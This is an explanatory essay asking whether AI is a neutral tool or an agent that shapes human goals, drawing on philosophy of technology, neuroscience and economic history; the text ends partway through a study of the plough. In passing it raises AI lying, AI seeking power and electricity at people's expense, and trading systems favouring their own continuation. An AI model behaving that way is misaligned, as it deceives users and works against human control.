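# Is AI a tool, or an agent that shapes human goals?

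## The hammer comparison and the two objections to it

The instrument view of technology is the view that a technology is a means to ends that its users set, and adds no ends of its own. Its stock example is the hammer. Someone wants a picture on the wall and the hammer helps to get it there, but the wish for the picture owes nothing to the hammer. Many engineers, scholars and users think of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, as a powerful instrument that serves whatever purpose a person brings to it. Critics of the comparison make two different claims against it. One is that tools, AI among them, change what their users want and do. The other is that some AI systems have goals of their own and so are agents, an agent being a system with goal-directed behaviour. (What more the word requires is in dispute.)

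At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI is an agent. He said a knife is a tool because the person holding it chooses whether to make a salad or commit a murder. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), which includes a transcript of the session, he describes AI as "a knife that can decide by itself" between the two. He added that AI can learn and change without help, invent new kinds of knives, and lie.

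Anoush Margaryan, who studies digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered an earlier statement of this view. Harari had said on *The Daily Show*, an American television programme, that AI is the first technology in history able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) called that way of thinking erroneous. She argues that people use AI to reach outcomes, and that the goals behind those outcomes are their own. An agent, in her view, acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and present machines do none of this. But she closes by warning that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic they encode, and so lose some of their autonomy. This warning implies that tools can change their users, so Margaryan partly accepts the claim that AI changes people even though she rejects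 the claim that it is an agent.

Margaryan also requires much more of an agent than Harari does. In a July 2026 interview published as *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), Harari defined a tool as something in your hands over which you have full control, and an agent as an entity that makes decisions. If making a decision means only selecting one course out of several, much ordinary software qualifies as an agent. A system could meet Harari's definition but not Margaryan's, and they would then disagree more about the word "agent" than about the system.

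### What the instrument view claims

The instrument view consists of three claims, but its defenders usually state only one, that the goals come from the user. For example, in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, reports writing to a colleague that humans have goals and intentions while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) reaches a similar position by drawing on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who observed that people stop noticing a hammer while they are using it. On this view, the human supplies the purpose and lives with the consequences, while the machine supplies the computation. A false statement from a chatbot is then a calibration error rather than a lie, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy.

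The view also requires that the tool leave those goals unchanged. The common saying that AI is just a tool and what matters is how you use it depends on this assumption, though defenders seldom state it. If using a tool changed what people wanted to use it for, they would have no fixed goal by which to judge whether they were using it well.

Finally, the user must be able to stop using the tool with tolerable loss and carry on as before. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a case where all three claims look plausible. A system predicts when equipment in a plant will need maintenance, and the operator, after some training, consults it and draws her own conclusions about the state of the plant. Her goal is to keep the plant running, as it was before the system arrived. She could switch the system off tomorrow, provided she can still judge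 the equipment without it.

These claims don't require a tool to be predictable or to stay idle until someone moves it. Engen (2026), in *Slutt å kalle KI et verktøy* ("Stop calling AI a tool"), argues that AI is not a tool because tools are predictable. The programmer Rich Hickey has argued that language models are automation, and that nobody can wield automation. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replies to Hickey that a compiler translates code and a spreadsheet recalculates its columns without anyone steering each step, yet people wield both by choosing the inputs and checking the results. On this view, people can judge a tool by how predictable it is, but it doesn't have to be predictable to be a tool. That seems right, since a chainsaw that kicks back is dangerous because it is hard to predict, but no one thinks it has goals.

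### Influence and agency

According to the objection from influence, AI is a tool, but tools still shape people's goals. In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) gives the example of cars, whose spread made American cities hard to walk in, however well any one person drives. The example also weakens the claim that users can put a tool down, since a driver who sells her car still lives in a city laid out for cars. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes a subtler influence, in which AI tools shape what people think they could achieve by making some possibilities visible and obscuring others.

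The information scientist Chirag Shah, who corresponded with Shneiderman, raised the same objection while agreeing with him about what AI is. Shah wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, reshape what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for a piece of knowledge. In his view, AI systems have these effects without having agency, because people deploy them as if they had it. Shah made this argument in a letter and gave no data, so his claims about these effects are hypotheses that researchers would have to test.

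According to the objection from agency, some AI systems pursue goals that their users did not give them. Harari's own examples support only a weaker claim, that AI can find unforeseen ways to reach goals that people set. One is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a new style of play. Another, which Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports, is an AI that is given millions of dollars and told to make more. People set the goal in both cases, winning in the first and profit in the second.

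The line between ends and means is less firm than that reply suggests. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that once people impose an end on a complex artefact, it will tend towards the means necessary to that end, even if nobody listed them. Further tendencies can arise by accident, when a complex system's parts interact with an environment its designers could not fully anticipate. A system told to make money may come to favour whatever keeps it trading, as a means to that end. Harari, as Infobae reports, has a similar fear that AI would push people aside without malice, because it needed more electricity and computing power. But derived goals can also be ordinary, as when an assistant sent out for milk acquires the goal of finding a shop. They threaten the user only where they conflict with something else she wants. Goals that serve no end anyone imposed would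 make AI much less like a hammer, and the claim that AI has them needs much stronger evidence.

A machine may also serve a goal that belongs to neither the user nor the machine. Margaryan cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's point that when agency appears to pass from people to machines, it actually passes to those who design and control the machines. For example, a shopping assistant that favours its owner's products serves a goal the shopper never chose, but it is still a tool, used by its owner.

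Influence and agency are independent of each other, and everyday examples fill all four combinations.

| | **No goals of its own** | **Pursues a goal** |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves its users' goals as they were** | A hammer, for someone hanging a picture | A chess program, for an owner who wants a game |
| **Changes its users' goals** | A mechanical clock | A salesperson on commission; an AI system, if both objections hold for it |

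The clock led people to work, eat and meet by the hour and to care about being on time, though it had no goals of its own. A chess program does pursue a goal, in the thin sense that it selects moves because they tend to lead to a win, but its owner may lose to it every evening without any change in what she wants.

Harari told a story at Davos, which he called part myth and part history, that is the same kind of example as the chess program. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots, and the mercenaries then took the country for themselves. The mercenaries had aims of their own, but nothing in the story changed what the Britons wanted. Proof that language models have no aims would therefore answer Harari but not address Shah's worry. A study in which chatbots didn't change people's opinions would not be evidence about whether the chatbots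 had goals.

Some AI systems can be tools while others are agents. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) separates "tool AI", specialised systems that people use on specific problems, from "agentic AI", which makes decisions on their behalf. It gives AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, as an example of AI that helps science without being agentic. Like the clock's lack of desires, a tool AI's lack of agency does not show that it has no influence on its users' goals.

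### Language models and "AI agents"

Most of the current debate is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes some text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again.

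The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, and compare its prediction at each position with the actual next token. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. If the text is "she moved to another city" and the model gave "city" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and styles of argument all help prediction, so the model learns a good deal of each without anyone entering them by hand.

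After this stage, a model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce four more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample conversations and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the others less so. For some requests, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. For others, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning thus raises the average score of answers the model wrote itself, whereas training on text lowers the average of −log *p* over words that people wrote.

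At Davos, Harari discussed the claim that AI is "just glorified autocomplete". He replied that people do not know where their own next word comes from either. A plainer reply is that the phrase describes the training on text but not the reinforcement learning, which selects behaviour by its results, much as a chess program selects moves. The finished model does not necessarily aim at a high score, however. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but many humans do not aim to do so.

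"AI agent" is the industry's term for a language model that runs in a loop with software it can operate. The user sets a task, and the model writes a command, such as a web search. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, from which the model computes its next command. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) traces the technique to Toolformer, a research project that showed language models can learn when to call a calculator, a search engine or a calendar, and with what input. Writing for general readers, Eadicicco (2026) contrasts chatbots that write responses with agents that handle some of the work in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*.

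In offices, such systems can set the terms on which people work. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the plan one system produces may become the task list everybody else follows. Software can have this influence without having desires, and calling it an "agent" does not settle whether it has any. Shneiderman objects that the word makes computers seem like people, and Huahai similarly objects to saying that software "conspires". A program that books train tickets in a loop is an AI agent in the industry's sense, even if the instrument view is entirely true of it.

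### Goals, preferences, values and attitudes

The claim that AI changes what people want is vague, because it could refer to their goals, preferences, values or attitudes. Suppose Ana, a nurse, has been offered a job in a city four hours away. Her *goal*, the outcome she aims at, is to run a ward within five years. Her *preference* is her ranking of the options: she would rather take the job than stay, and rather stay than commute every week. A *value* is a lasting standard for choosing across situations. One of Ana's values is closeness to her family, which also guides how she spends her holidays and who she would lend money to. An *attitude* is an opinion on one issue, such as her belief that big cities are bad places to bring up children.

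Each of these can change without the others. If Ana learns from a chatbot that rents are twice what she had assumed, she may now rank staying first, even though her goal and values haven't changed. A well-informed friend would have had the same effect, and a defender of the instrument view can easily accept this. If the chatbot leaves out a vacancy at a nearby hospital, her ranking of the options she knows about stays the same, but the list is shorter than it should be. If the conversation persuades her that children do well in cities, one of her attitudes has changed, whether or not her decision does.

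Ana's values would have changed if, after a year of discussing her career with the system, she no longer considered closeness to her family in any of her choices. The change would show in decisions unrelated to the job. Of these cases, this is the hardest to reconcile with the hammer comparison and also the hardest to detect. A questionnaire before and after one conversation can detect a new attitude, but to establish a change in values, a researcher would have to follow Ana's choices across many situations, for long enough to see whether the change lasted.

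## Whether tools are neutral means

The value-neutrality thesis is the view that technological artefacts contain no values, so only people's uses of them can be good or bad. It supports the instrument view, because a thing without values seems unable to change its user's values. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer that doesn't care whether its owner builds a house or crushes a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry has written that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Heyndels (2023) quotes both in *Technology and Neutrality* and observes that people often assert the thesis as obvious. The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues for it at length in a 2014 chapter, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

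### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. By this definition a bridge doesn't contain a value, because it doesn't endorse anything. Pitt asks anyone who disagrees to say where in the bridge the value is. The numbers on the blueprint are all measurements, such as the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed. The finished bridge consists of stone and pavement, which have weight and colour, unlike a value.

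An artefact also means different things to different people. Pitt's example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech. The university's president may see prestige in it, the players a route to a professional career, and the students everything good about the university. The stadium is the same for all of them, so if it held values, it would be hard to say whose values they were.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's reply to the claim that technology embodies values. Engineers who choose a cheaper method of casting a concrete ceiling have weighed cost against safety, and one could say that the ceiling embodies their judgement. Pitt would call this true but trivial, since human decisions in general involve such weighing. He also thinks that talk of values in machines does harm, because it lets people blame the machine for what they chose to do with it.

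Someone can believe that technology is neutral without believing that it does good. Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, writes that people have often done bad things with technology, and argues that we should criticize the people rather than the technology. An essay from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of emerging technologies, says this position is attractive because, for most of history, people had to conceive, make and use every technology, so there was always someone to praise or blame.

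Critics of neutrality make three claims: that an artefact has values, that it makes some uses easier than others, and that it changes what people want. Pitt's thesis conflicts only with the first, so he can accept that artefacts make some uses easier. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that guns are much more "biased" towards killing than pillows are, though people have killed with pillows. The physics of a bullet is enough to explain the difference. Vanamölder and Vanamölder's *Praise tools!* regards AI as just another tool but still says that new technology changes methods and standards. Carpenters who once cut elaborate joints now mostly use metal brackets and screws.

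Pitt can accept that artefacts change what people want, since something can do that without having values, as rain does when it makes people want umbrellas. This is harder to reconcile with the instrument view, which requires a tool to leave its user's goals unchanged. Pitt could therefore be right about where values reside even if the hammer comparison fails for AI.

### Finding values in an artefact

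Miller objects that Pitt's definition risks settling the question in advance. If values are endorsements, artefacts can't have them, whatever anyone finds in a blueprint. Miller instead defines a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. One of his examples is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down.

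The condition is stricter than it looks, since a city could reply that armrests help elderly people stand up. No such reply is possible for Miller's gravest example, the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz analysed. They had extra chambers to speed up cremation, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart.

Heyndels also rejects neutrality but finds Miller's replies to Pitt unconvincing. Miller argues, for example, that a danger sign embodies safety because only a sign with the right shape and reflective surface can deliver the warning. Heyndels answers that a defender of neutrality can agree and still hold that the metal itself is neutral. He thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as mere physical objects. No one could tell from a full list of a hammer's mass, shape and position that it is broken, because calling it broken compares it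 with what it is for. Investigators can establish what a bench or a sea dike is for, just as biologists establish that hearts are for pumping blood. If functions count as facts about artefacts, so can the values connected to those functions, such as safety in the case of the dike.

This answers Pitt's challenge, since by his standard nobody could point to the fact that a bridge is a bridge either. A defender might still say that safety is the value of the people who built the dike, and that the dike only records it, much as a letter records its writer's meaning. But this dispute matters little to whether AI changes people's goals, because a dike can embody safety without making anyone care more about being safe.

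### Bridges, stairs and power

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". He thought some technologies are political by nature. Van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, gives Winner's example of the atomic bomb, which Winner thought required an authoritarian structure to control its risks. Other artefacts are political because of a design that could have been different. One example is the huge concrete plazas that American universities built around 1970 to defuse student demonstrations.

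Winner's best-known example of a political design is a group of roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, New York, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* attributes their low height to Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s. Buses could not pass under them, so people who depended on buses, many of them Black, could not reach the beaches by those roads, and no official had to turn them away.

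Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, disputed the story, as did Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper in the same year. The parkways were already closed to buses and other commercial vehicles, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out, and buses ran to Jones Beach by other roads. But the planning historian Thomas Campanella reported in 2017 that the overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on comparable parkways. This fits Winner's account but does not prove a motive.

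How much the dispute over the bridges matters depends on what the example is meant to prove. Heyndels notes that Pitt says artefacts *cannot* embody values, so even an invented bridge could serve as a counterexample. Winner's claim that artefacts settle political questions in practice needs real cases. Miller gives a firmer one, the New York subway, whose staircases and narrow platforms keep out many people with disabilities. To make it accessible, the city would have to dig up much of the system and move water, electricity and communications lines. Most of the stairs remain even though attitudes to disability have changed a great deal since engineers built the subway.

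The subway also shows that use isn't all that matters. A station with only stairs keeps wheelchair users out even when everyone uses the stairs as intended. A defender of neutrality can accept this as an extreme case of an artefact making some activities easier and others impossible. It involves no change in desires, since a wheelchair user who can't get into the station may still want to travel as much as ever. And if the story about Moses is true, the bridges served his purposes just as a hammer serves the purposes of the person using it.

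### Heidegger and Latour on the user

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Martin Heidegger called it correct to define technology as a means to human ends, but he thought this definition missed what is distinctive about modern technology, which is the way it makes things appear. To someone planning a power station on the Rhine, the river looks like a supply of water pressure. Van de Poel describes this as an outlook in which everything, including other people, appears as a resource or a means to an end. Heidegger thought people are most blind to this outlook when they regard technology as neutral.

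Van de Poel places Heidegger among the thinkers who treated technology as a force that develops largely by itself and that people can hardly resist. Winner thought that technology only seems autonomous because people misconceive it. Heidegger's claim also covers power stations and language models alike, so it can't explain why one of them would change its users more than the other. A defender of neutrality could add that the outlook came first, and that people who already saw rivers as resources built the power stations. Heidegger gave no test to separate cause from effect. But he did recognize that people can only want what they have noticed or imagined, which the instrument view leaves out.

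In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), the French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person and a gun change each other when the person picks it up. He rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the reply that people do. A man who wants to hurt somebody in a quarrel may come to want to kill once he is holding a gun. Latour attributed this new goal to the man and the gun together. He was willing to call the gun an actor too, but he did not mean that it has desires.

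The phrase "not the same person" can mean that the man has new abilities, which is true of anybody holding a loaded gun, or that his desires have changed, which may be true of some people and false of others. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero. He knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Both men gained the ability to shoot someone, but only Canada describes a change in himself. Latour's example is persuasive partly because nobody disputes the new ability, and the new desire seems to follow from it.

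Pitt would answer that the gun did not make Canada do anything and that Canada could still choose. An essay from Santa Clara University agrees that people do the killing but argues that a gun can affect its owner's emotions and values and incline him to behave in certain ways. Both points can be true, since a person can become more inclined to do something and still be free not to do it. Neither Latour's argument nor two memoirs can show how often guns have this effect, which is a question for psychologists.

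### How an ultrasound scan creates a decision

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek uses the word *mediation* for the way a technology changes what its users perceive, what they can do and what they regard as a choice. His 2008 study of obstetric ultrasound is a better test of whether tools are neutral than the example of the gun, because it depends less on how the device makes anyone feel.

A couple in the twelfth week of a pregnancy want a child and hope it will be healthy. Before prenatal testing existed, they would have learnt about most congenital conditions at the birth and would have had nothing to decide beforehand.

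An ultrasound scan changes what expectant parents perceive. The foetus, a few centimetres long, fills the screen and looks like a separate being, with little of the mother's body in view. Both parents can see it weeks before the mother could feel it move. Verbeek argues that they therefore come to experience it as an individual person.

The sonographer then measures the layer of fluid at the back of the foetus's neck. A thicker layer goes with a higher chance of Down's syndrome, which doctors estimate by combining the measurement with the mother's age and a blood test. If the estimate is, say, 1 in 80, the parents now see the foetus as a possible patient as well as a child.

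Once they have the estimate, the couple can ask for amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle. The test gives a nearly certain answer but carries a small risk of miscarriage. If the result is positive, they can continue the pregnancy or, where the law allows it, end it. They can also decline the test and wait. Parents now have some choice about something that earlier parents could only accept as fate.

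Now that the couple can have a scan, staying at home means choosing to decline it. Their great-grandparents made no such choice, because nobody offered them prenatal screening. Miller describes a similar mechanism in sport. Early in the modern Olympics, judges determined the winner of a sprint by eye, but the sport required photo-finish cameras soon after they became available. Once something becomes possible, people may come to expect it of any responsible person. If parents decline a scan, relatives, doctors or the parents themselves may hold them responsible for what follows.

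By this stage, the couple may have goals they could not have had before, such as finding out by the sixteenth week whether the foetus has Down's syndrome. A defender of neutrality will say that this is only a means to something they already wanted. They hoped for a healthy child, and the scan gave them information, much as the chatbot told Ana, the nurse with the job offer, what rents really were. That is a fair description of some couples, but others simply wanted a child and had never asked themselves whether they would continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome. The scan makes them face that question without answering it, and their answer will be a more definite goal than the one they arrived with. A device can therefore give rise to a goal without containing one, because it brings an outcome under people's control and they then have to work out what they want.

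However, the scanner does not favour either answer. Seeing the foetus may make the parents feel attached to it and make an abortion harder to contemplate, while the neck measurement may lead them to consider one. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that the scanner has values of its own. It also does not establish that the parents' lasting values have changed, since they may be applying old convictions to a new situation. Van de Poel argues that values do sometimes change along with technology, because new devices create new moral problems. Verbeek's case shows how such a change could begin, but one couple's decision would not be evidence that it had happened.

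Other people also help create the couple's decision. A health service offers the scan at a set week, doctors choose which measurements to report, and legislators determine whether the couple may end the pregnancy. In a country that forbids abortion, parents have much less to decide after the same scan. This is the best reply available to a defender of neutrality, because it moves responsibility back to people. But those people are mostly not the couple, who did not design the scanner or write the rules and can't undo their new position by using the scanner more wisely.

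### Whether a tool must be wielded

In an article of 11 October 2026, Rich Hickey argued that nobody can wield a language model, because using one lacks the intention, feedback, direction and expertise that go into using a tool. Huahai replied the next day by describing a programmer who asks a model to explain unfamiliar code, challenges the explanation, inspects the source, tests a proposed change, rejects it and refines the request. She has a purpose and gets feedback, and she needs expertise to know when the answer is wrong.

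Huahai concedes to Hickey that people who hand over their work can lose opportunities to learn. Someone who accepts a summary in place of a paper misses much of what they would have learned from reading it. But another reader can read the whole paper and then use the model to question her own interpretation. Huahai therefore prefers to distinguish between using a tool skillfully and delegating work without enough understanding or oversight. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan make the compatible argument that AI development can move toward total automation or toward systems that work with people.

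Huahai has the stronger argument in this exchange, because "wielding" describes how someone uses a thing on a given occasion. The same model can be an instrument on one occasion and a substitute for thinking on another.

But being able to wield a thing does not make it neutral. A sonographer wields an ultrasound probe skillfully, yet the scan still leaves the expectant parents with a decision to make. Likewise, a programmer who directs a language model with great skill might start to want different projects because the model has made them feasible. L. M. Sacasas (2026), in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, calls AI an environment that people are in. "Environment" describes the parents' relation to the ultrasound better than "tool" does, because they never hold the probe.

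## How tools changed people before computers

Showing that a tool has changed what its users want requires measurements, though philosophers can explain how it might. Researchers have taken such measurements for tools much older than the computer, and they report changes in the brain after a few minutes of use, changes that come with learning, changes in anatomy over many generations, and changes in what societies think is right. Only the last has much to do with goals, although people often cite all four as proof that tools remake their users.

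### A rake in a monkey's hand

In 1996 Atsushi Iriki and colleagues published recordings from the brains of Japanese macaques that had learnt to pull in food with a rake. These monkeys do not normally use tools in the wild, but they learnt to use the rake in two weeks of intensive training, according to Iriki's later account of the work, *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*.

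The researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal lobe, a part of the brain that combines touch with vision. Each neuron fired both when something touched the monkey's hand and when the monkey saw something near the hand. A neuron's visual receptive field is the region where seeing something makes it fire. Before the monkey used the rake, this field covered the space around the hand. After the monkey had raked in food for a few minutes, the field also extended along the rake. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the expansion faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

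Iriki concluded that the rake had become part of the monkey's body schema, the brain's model of where the body is and how far it extends. *Tool-use*, a review of later research, gives a more modest interpretation, that the neurons track the space the monkey can reach. A rake enlarges that space whether or not the monkey feels that its arm has grown.

Longer training may also alter the brain's structure. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes an experiment in which three macaques learnt to use a rake while researchers scanned their brains. At the handful of points that changed most, grey matter increased by up to 17%. The first increases appeared after a week, and they generally peaked when the monkeys stopped getting better at the task. But three animals is a very small sample.

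Other researchers later claimed that tools extend the space around the human body too. The psychologist Nicholas Holmes tested this with a task described in *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*. A participant holds a long tool in each hand, feels a vibration on the thumb or a finger, and presses a pedal to report where it was. Meanwhile, a light flashes near the handle, shaft or tip of a tool. A light in a misleading position makes people slower or less accurate, usually most when it is close to the hand. If using a tool stretched the space around the hand, lights beside the shaft and at the tip should both interfere more.

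Holmes and his colleagues, however, found that after people had worked with the tips of the tools, lights at the tips interfered more than lights halfway along the shaft. When people had used only the handles, the interference was strongest near their hands. Holmes, Calvert and Spence (2007), in *Tool use changes multisensory interactions in seconds*, also found that the effects changed within seconds, which fits a shift of attention better than a change in the brain's map of the body. Holmes later re-analysed six published experiments and an unpublished one, and again found that tools do not literally extend the space around the body. The effects were small overall.

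This criticism applies to the human experiments but not to the recordings from the macaques. But even on Iriki's interpretation, the rake didn't change the monkeys' goal, which was to get the food.

### Learning to read

Writing takes years to master, so it has more time than simpler tools to change its users. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had learnt as adults, and 31 had learnt as children. Those who learnt as adults mattered because most earlier studies had compared people who went to school with people who did not, and so could not separate the effects of reading from those of everything else that schools teach.

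In the scanner, participants looked at sentences, strings of letters, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The visual word form area, a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere, responded more strongly to writing in better readers. Differences in reading skill accounted for about 46% of the variation in its response to letter strings. In people who could read, written sentences also activated almost all of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech.

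Learning to read also changed how the brain responds to speech and to images other than words. One region that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. The earliest visual area of the cortex also responded more strongly in literate people to horizontal checkerboards, but not to vertical ones, presumably because Portuguese is written horizontally. Nearly all these differences also appeared in people who had learnt to read as adults. A later review by Dehaene and three co-authors, summarised in *Behavioural and Cerebral Changes Induced by Reading Acquisition* (Church-Lang, 2015), again concluded that literacy changes the brain even when people learn to read late in life.

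Learning to read might also weaken other abilities. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a brain area for it, so Dehaene argues that reading takes over areas that used to do other work. In the visual word form area, the illiterate participants responded more to faces than literate people of similar social background. Dehaene and colleagues raised the possibility that good readers are worse at perceiving faces, but they did not test it, and they described the competition between words and faces as modest. The strongest responses to faces were just as strong in good readers, and only the surrounding tissue responded less. In 2019, Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues reported a larger study in India, in which literacy did not reduce the brain's responses to faces or other objects.

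The main weakness of the 2010 study is that it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learnt to read. Such a design can easily confuse differences in background with effects of reading. For example, better readers responded more strongly to faces and houses in some areas outside the visual word form area, but closer analysis suggested that the difference was between city dwellers and country people. The effects in the visual word form area itself are more secure, because they also appeared when the study compared illiterate and literate adults of the same social background.

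The study didn't measure what participants wanted, so its findings bear more on the instrument view's requirement that users can stop using a tool and carry on as before. Literate people who look at a street sign in their own language can't choose to see only shapes. When the literate participants judged whether a sound they heard was a real word, their visual word form area became active, though the task required no spelling.

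### Stone tools and cooking

A toolmaker's skill does not pass into her genes, so her children have to learn it themselves. Tools can still change a species by changing which physical traits help its members survive and reproduce. If people with stronger thumbs cut up more meat and raise more children, strong thumbs become more common.

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. The modern human hand suits such tools well because its thumb is long compared with the fingers and can press firmly against their tips. In experiments, some ways of making and using stone tools put heavy loads on the thumb. Toolmaking may therefore have shaped the hand.

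But Sergio Almécija and colleagues argued in 2015 that the proportions of the human hand have changed little since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which lived millions of years before the tools at Lomekwi were made. In 2010, Campbell Rolian and colleagues had already suggested that selection for feet that walk and run well could have reshaped the hands as a side effect, because fingers and toes develop under much the same genetic control. Toolmaking may have refined a hand that was already good at gripping.

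The human brain also roughly tripled in size over the period in which stone tools became more elaborate. Tools may have favoured bigger brains, bigger brains may have produced better tools, or both. *Triadic niche construction* proposes a loop in which people change their surroundings with tools and the new surroundings favour different brains. The word "scenario" in its subtitle is fair, because macaques that learn to use a rake in two weeks can show how a brain adapts in one lifetime but not how a species evolved.

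The evidence about cooking is better. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking explains why *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, had smaller teeth and probably a smaller gut than its ancestors. Heat softens food and releases more of its energy. In a 2011 experiment by Rachel Carmody, Wrangham and a colleague, mice kept their weight better on cooked meat and sweet potato than on the same foods raw. People today seem to need cooked food. In 1999, Corinna Koebnick and colleagues surveyed Germans on long-term raw diets and found that about 30% of the women under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating.

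The evidence for early fire use may be too recent to support Wrangham's claim that cooking produced *Homo erectus*. The oldest widely accepted traces of fire in a place where people lived, from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are about one million years old, and signs of regular fire use are much more recent. Stone tools could also have had some of the effects that Wrangham attributes to fire. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman estimated in 2016 that early humans whose diet was one-third meat, and who sliced the meat and pounded their root vegetables, would have chewed 17% less often and 26% less forcefully. The experiments support the claim that humans now depend on cooking, but the claim about *Homo erectus* remains unproven, and no one can test it by comparing our ancestors with a similar group that never used fire.

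If Wrangham is even partly right, cooking left humans unable to live well on raw food, so they had to want firewood, which their ancestors could ignore. This is a new goal, though a defender of the instrument view could call it a new means to the old goal of eating.

### The plough and women's work

The most ambitious study of whether tools change values is about the plough. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped beliefs about where women belong. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe or digging stick. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and it is hard to combine with looking after small children. Men in plough societies therefore took over the fields while women worked at home. Boserup thought people came to see this arrangement as natural and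 continued to do so after most of them had left farming.

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea with a database describing 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. They matched these groups to a map of 7,612 present-day languages and to population data to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors ploughed. They also found, as Boserup had assumed, that women did a smaller share of the farm work in groups that used the plough, by 0.88 on a five-point scale.

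Their basic calculation for the present day has this form:

women's participation = *a* + *b* × (plough share) + effects of other factors

The plough share runs from 0 to 1, so *b* is the expected difference between a country where everybody's ancestors ploughed and one where nobody's did, if the two are alike in the other factors. Across 165 countries, *b* was −12.4 percentage points for the proportion of women who were in the labour force, which averaged about 51%. Women also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament where more people had ancestors who ploughed.

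Attitudes followed the same pattern. In the World Values Survey, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. People living where everyone's ancestors had ploughed were about 19 percentage points more likely to agree than people living where nobody's had.

The causation could also run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt a tool that suited men. Alesina and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing places that were similar in climate, livestock, political organisation and income, and then in many other respects, including religion, wars and a communist past. The gap in women's employment stayed between 9 and 15 points. But the data do not include earlier beliefs about women, the most important factor, so no one could hold them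 constant.

The economists therefore looked for something that had led people to adopt the plough but that attitudes to women could not have influenced. They chose soil and climate, which affect which crops grow well in a place. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them in a short time. When the economists used only the differences in plough use that crop suitability predicted, the estimated gap in employment grew to 21.6 points.

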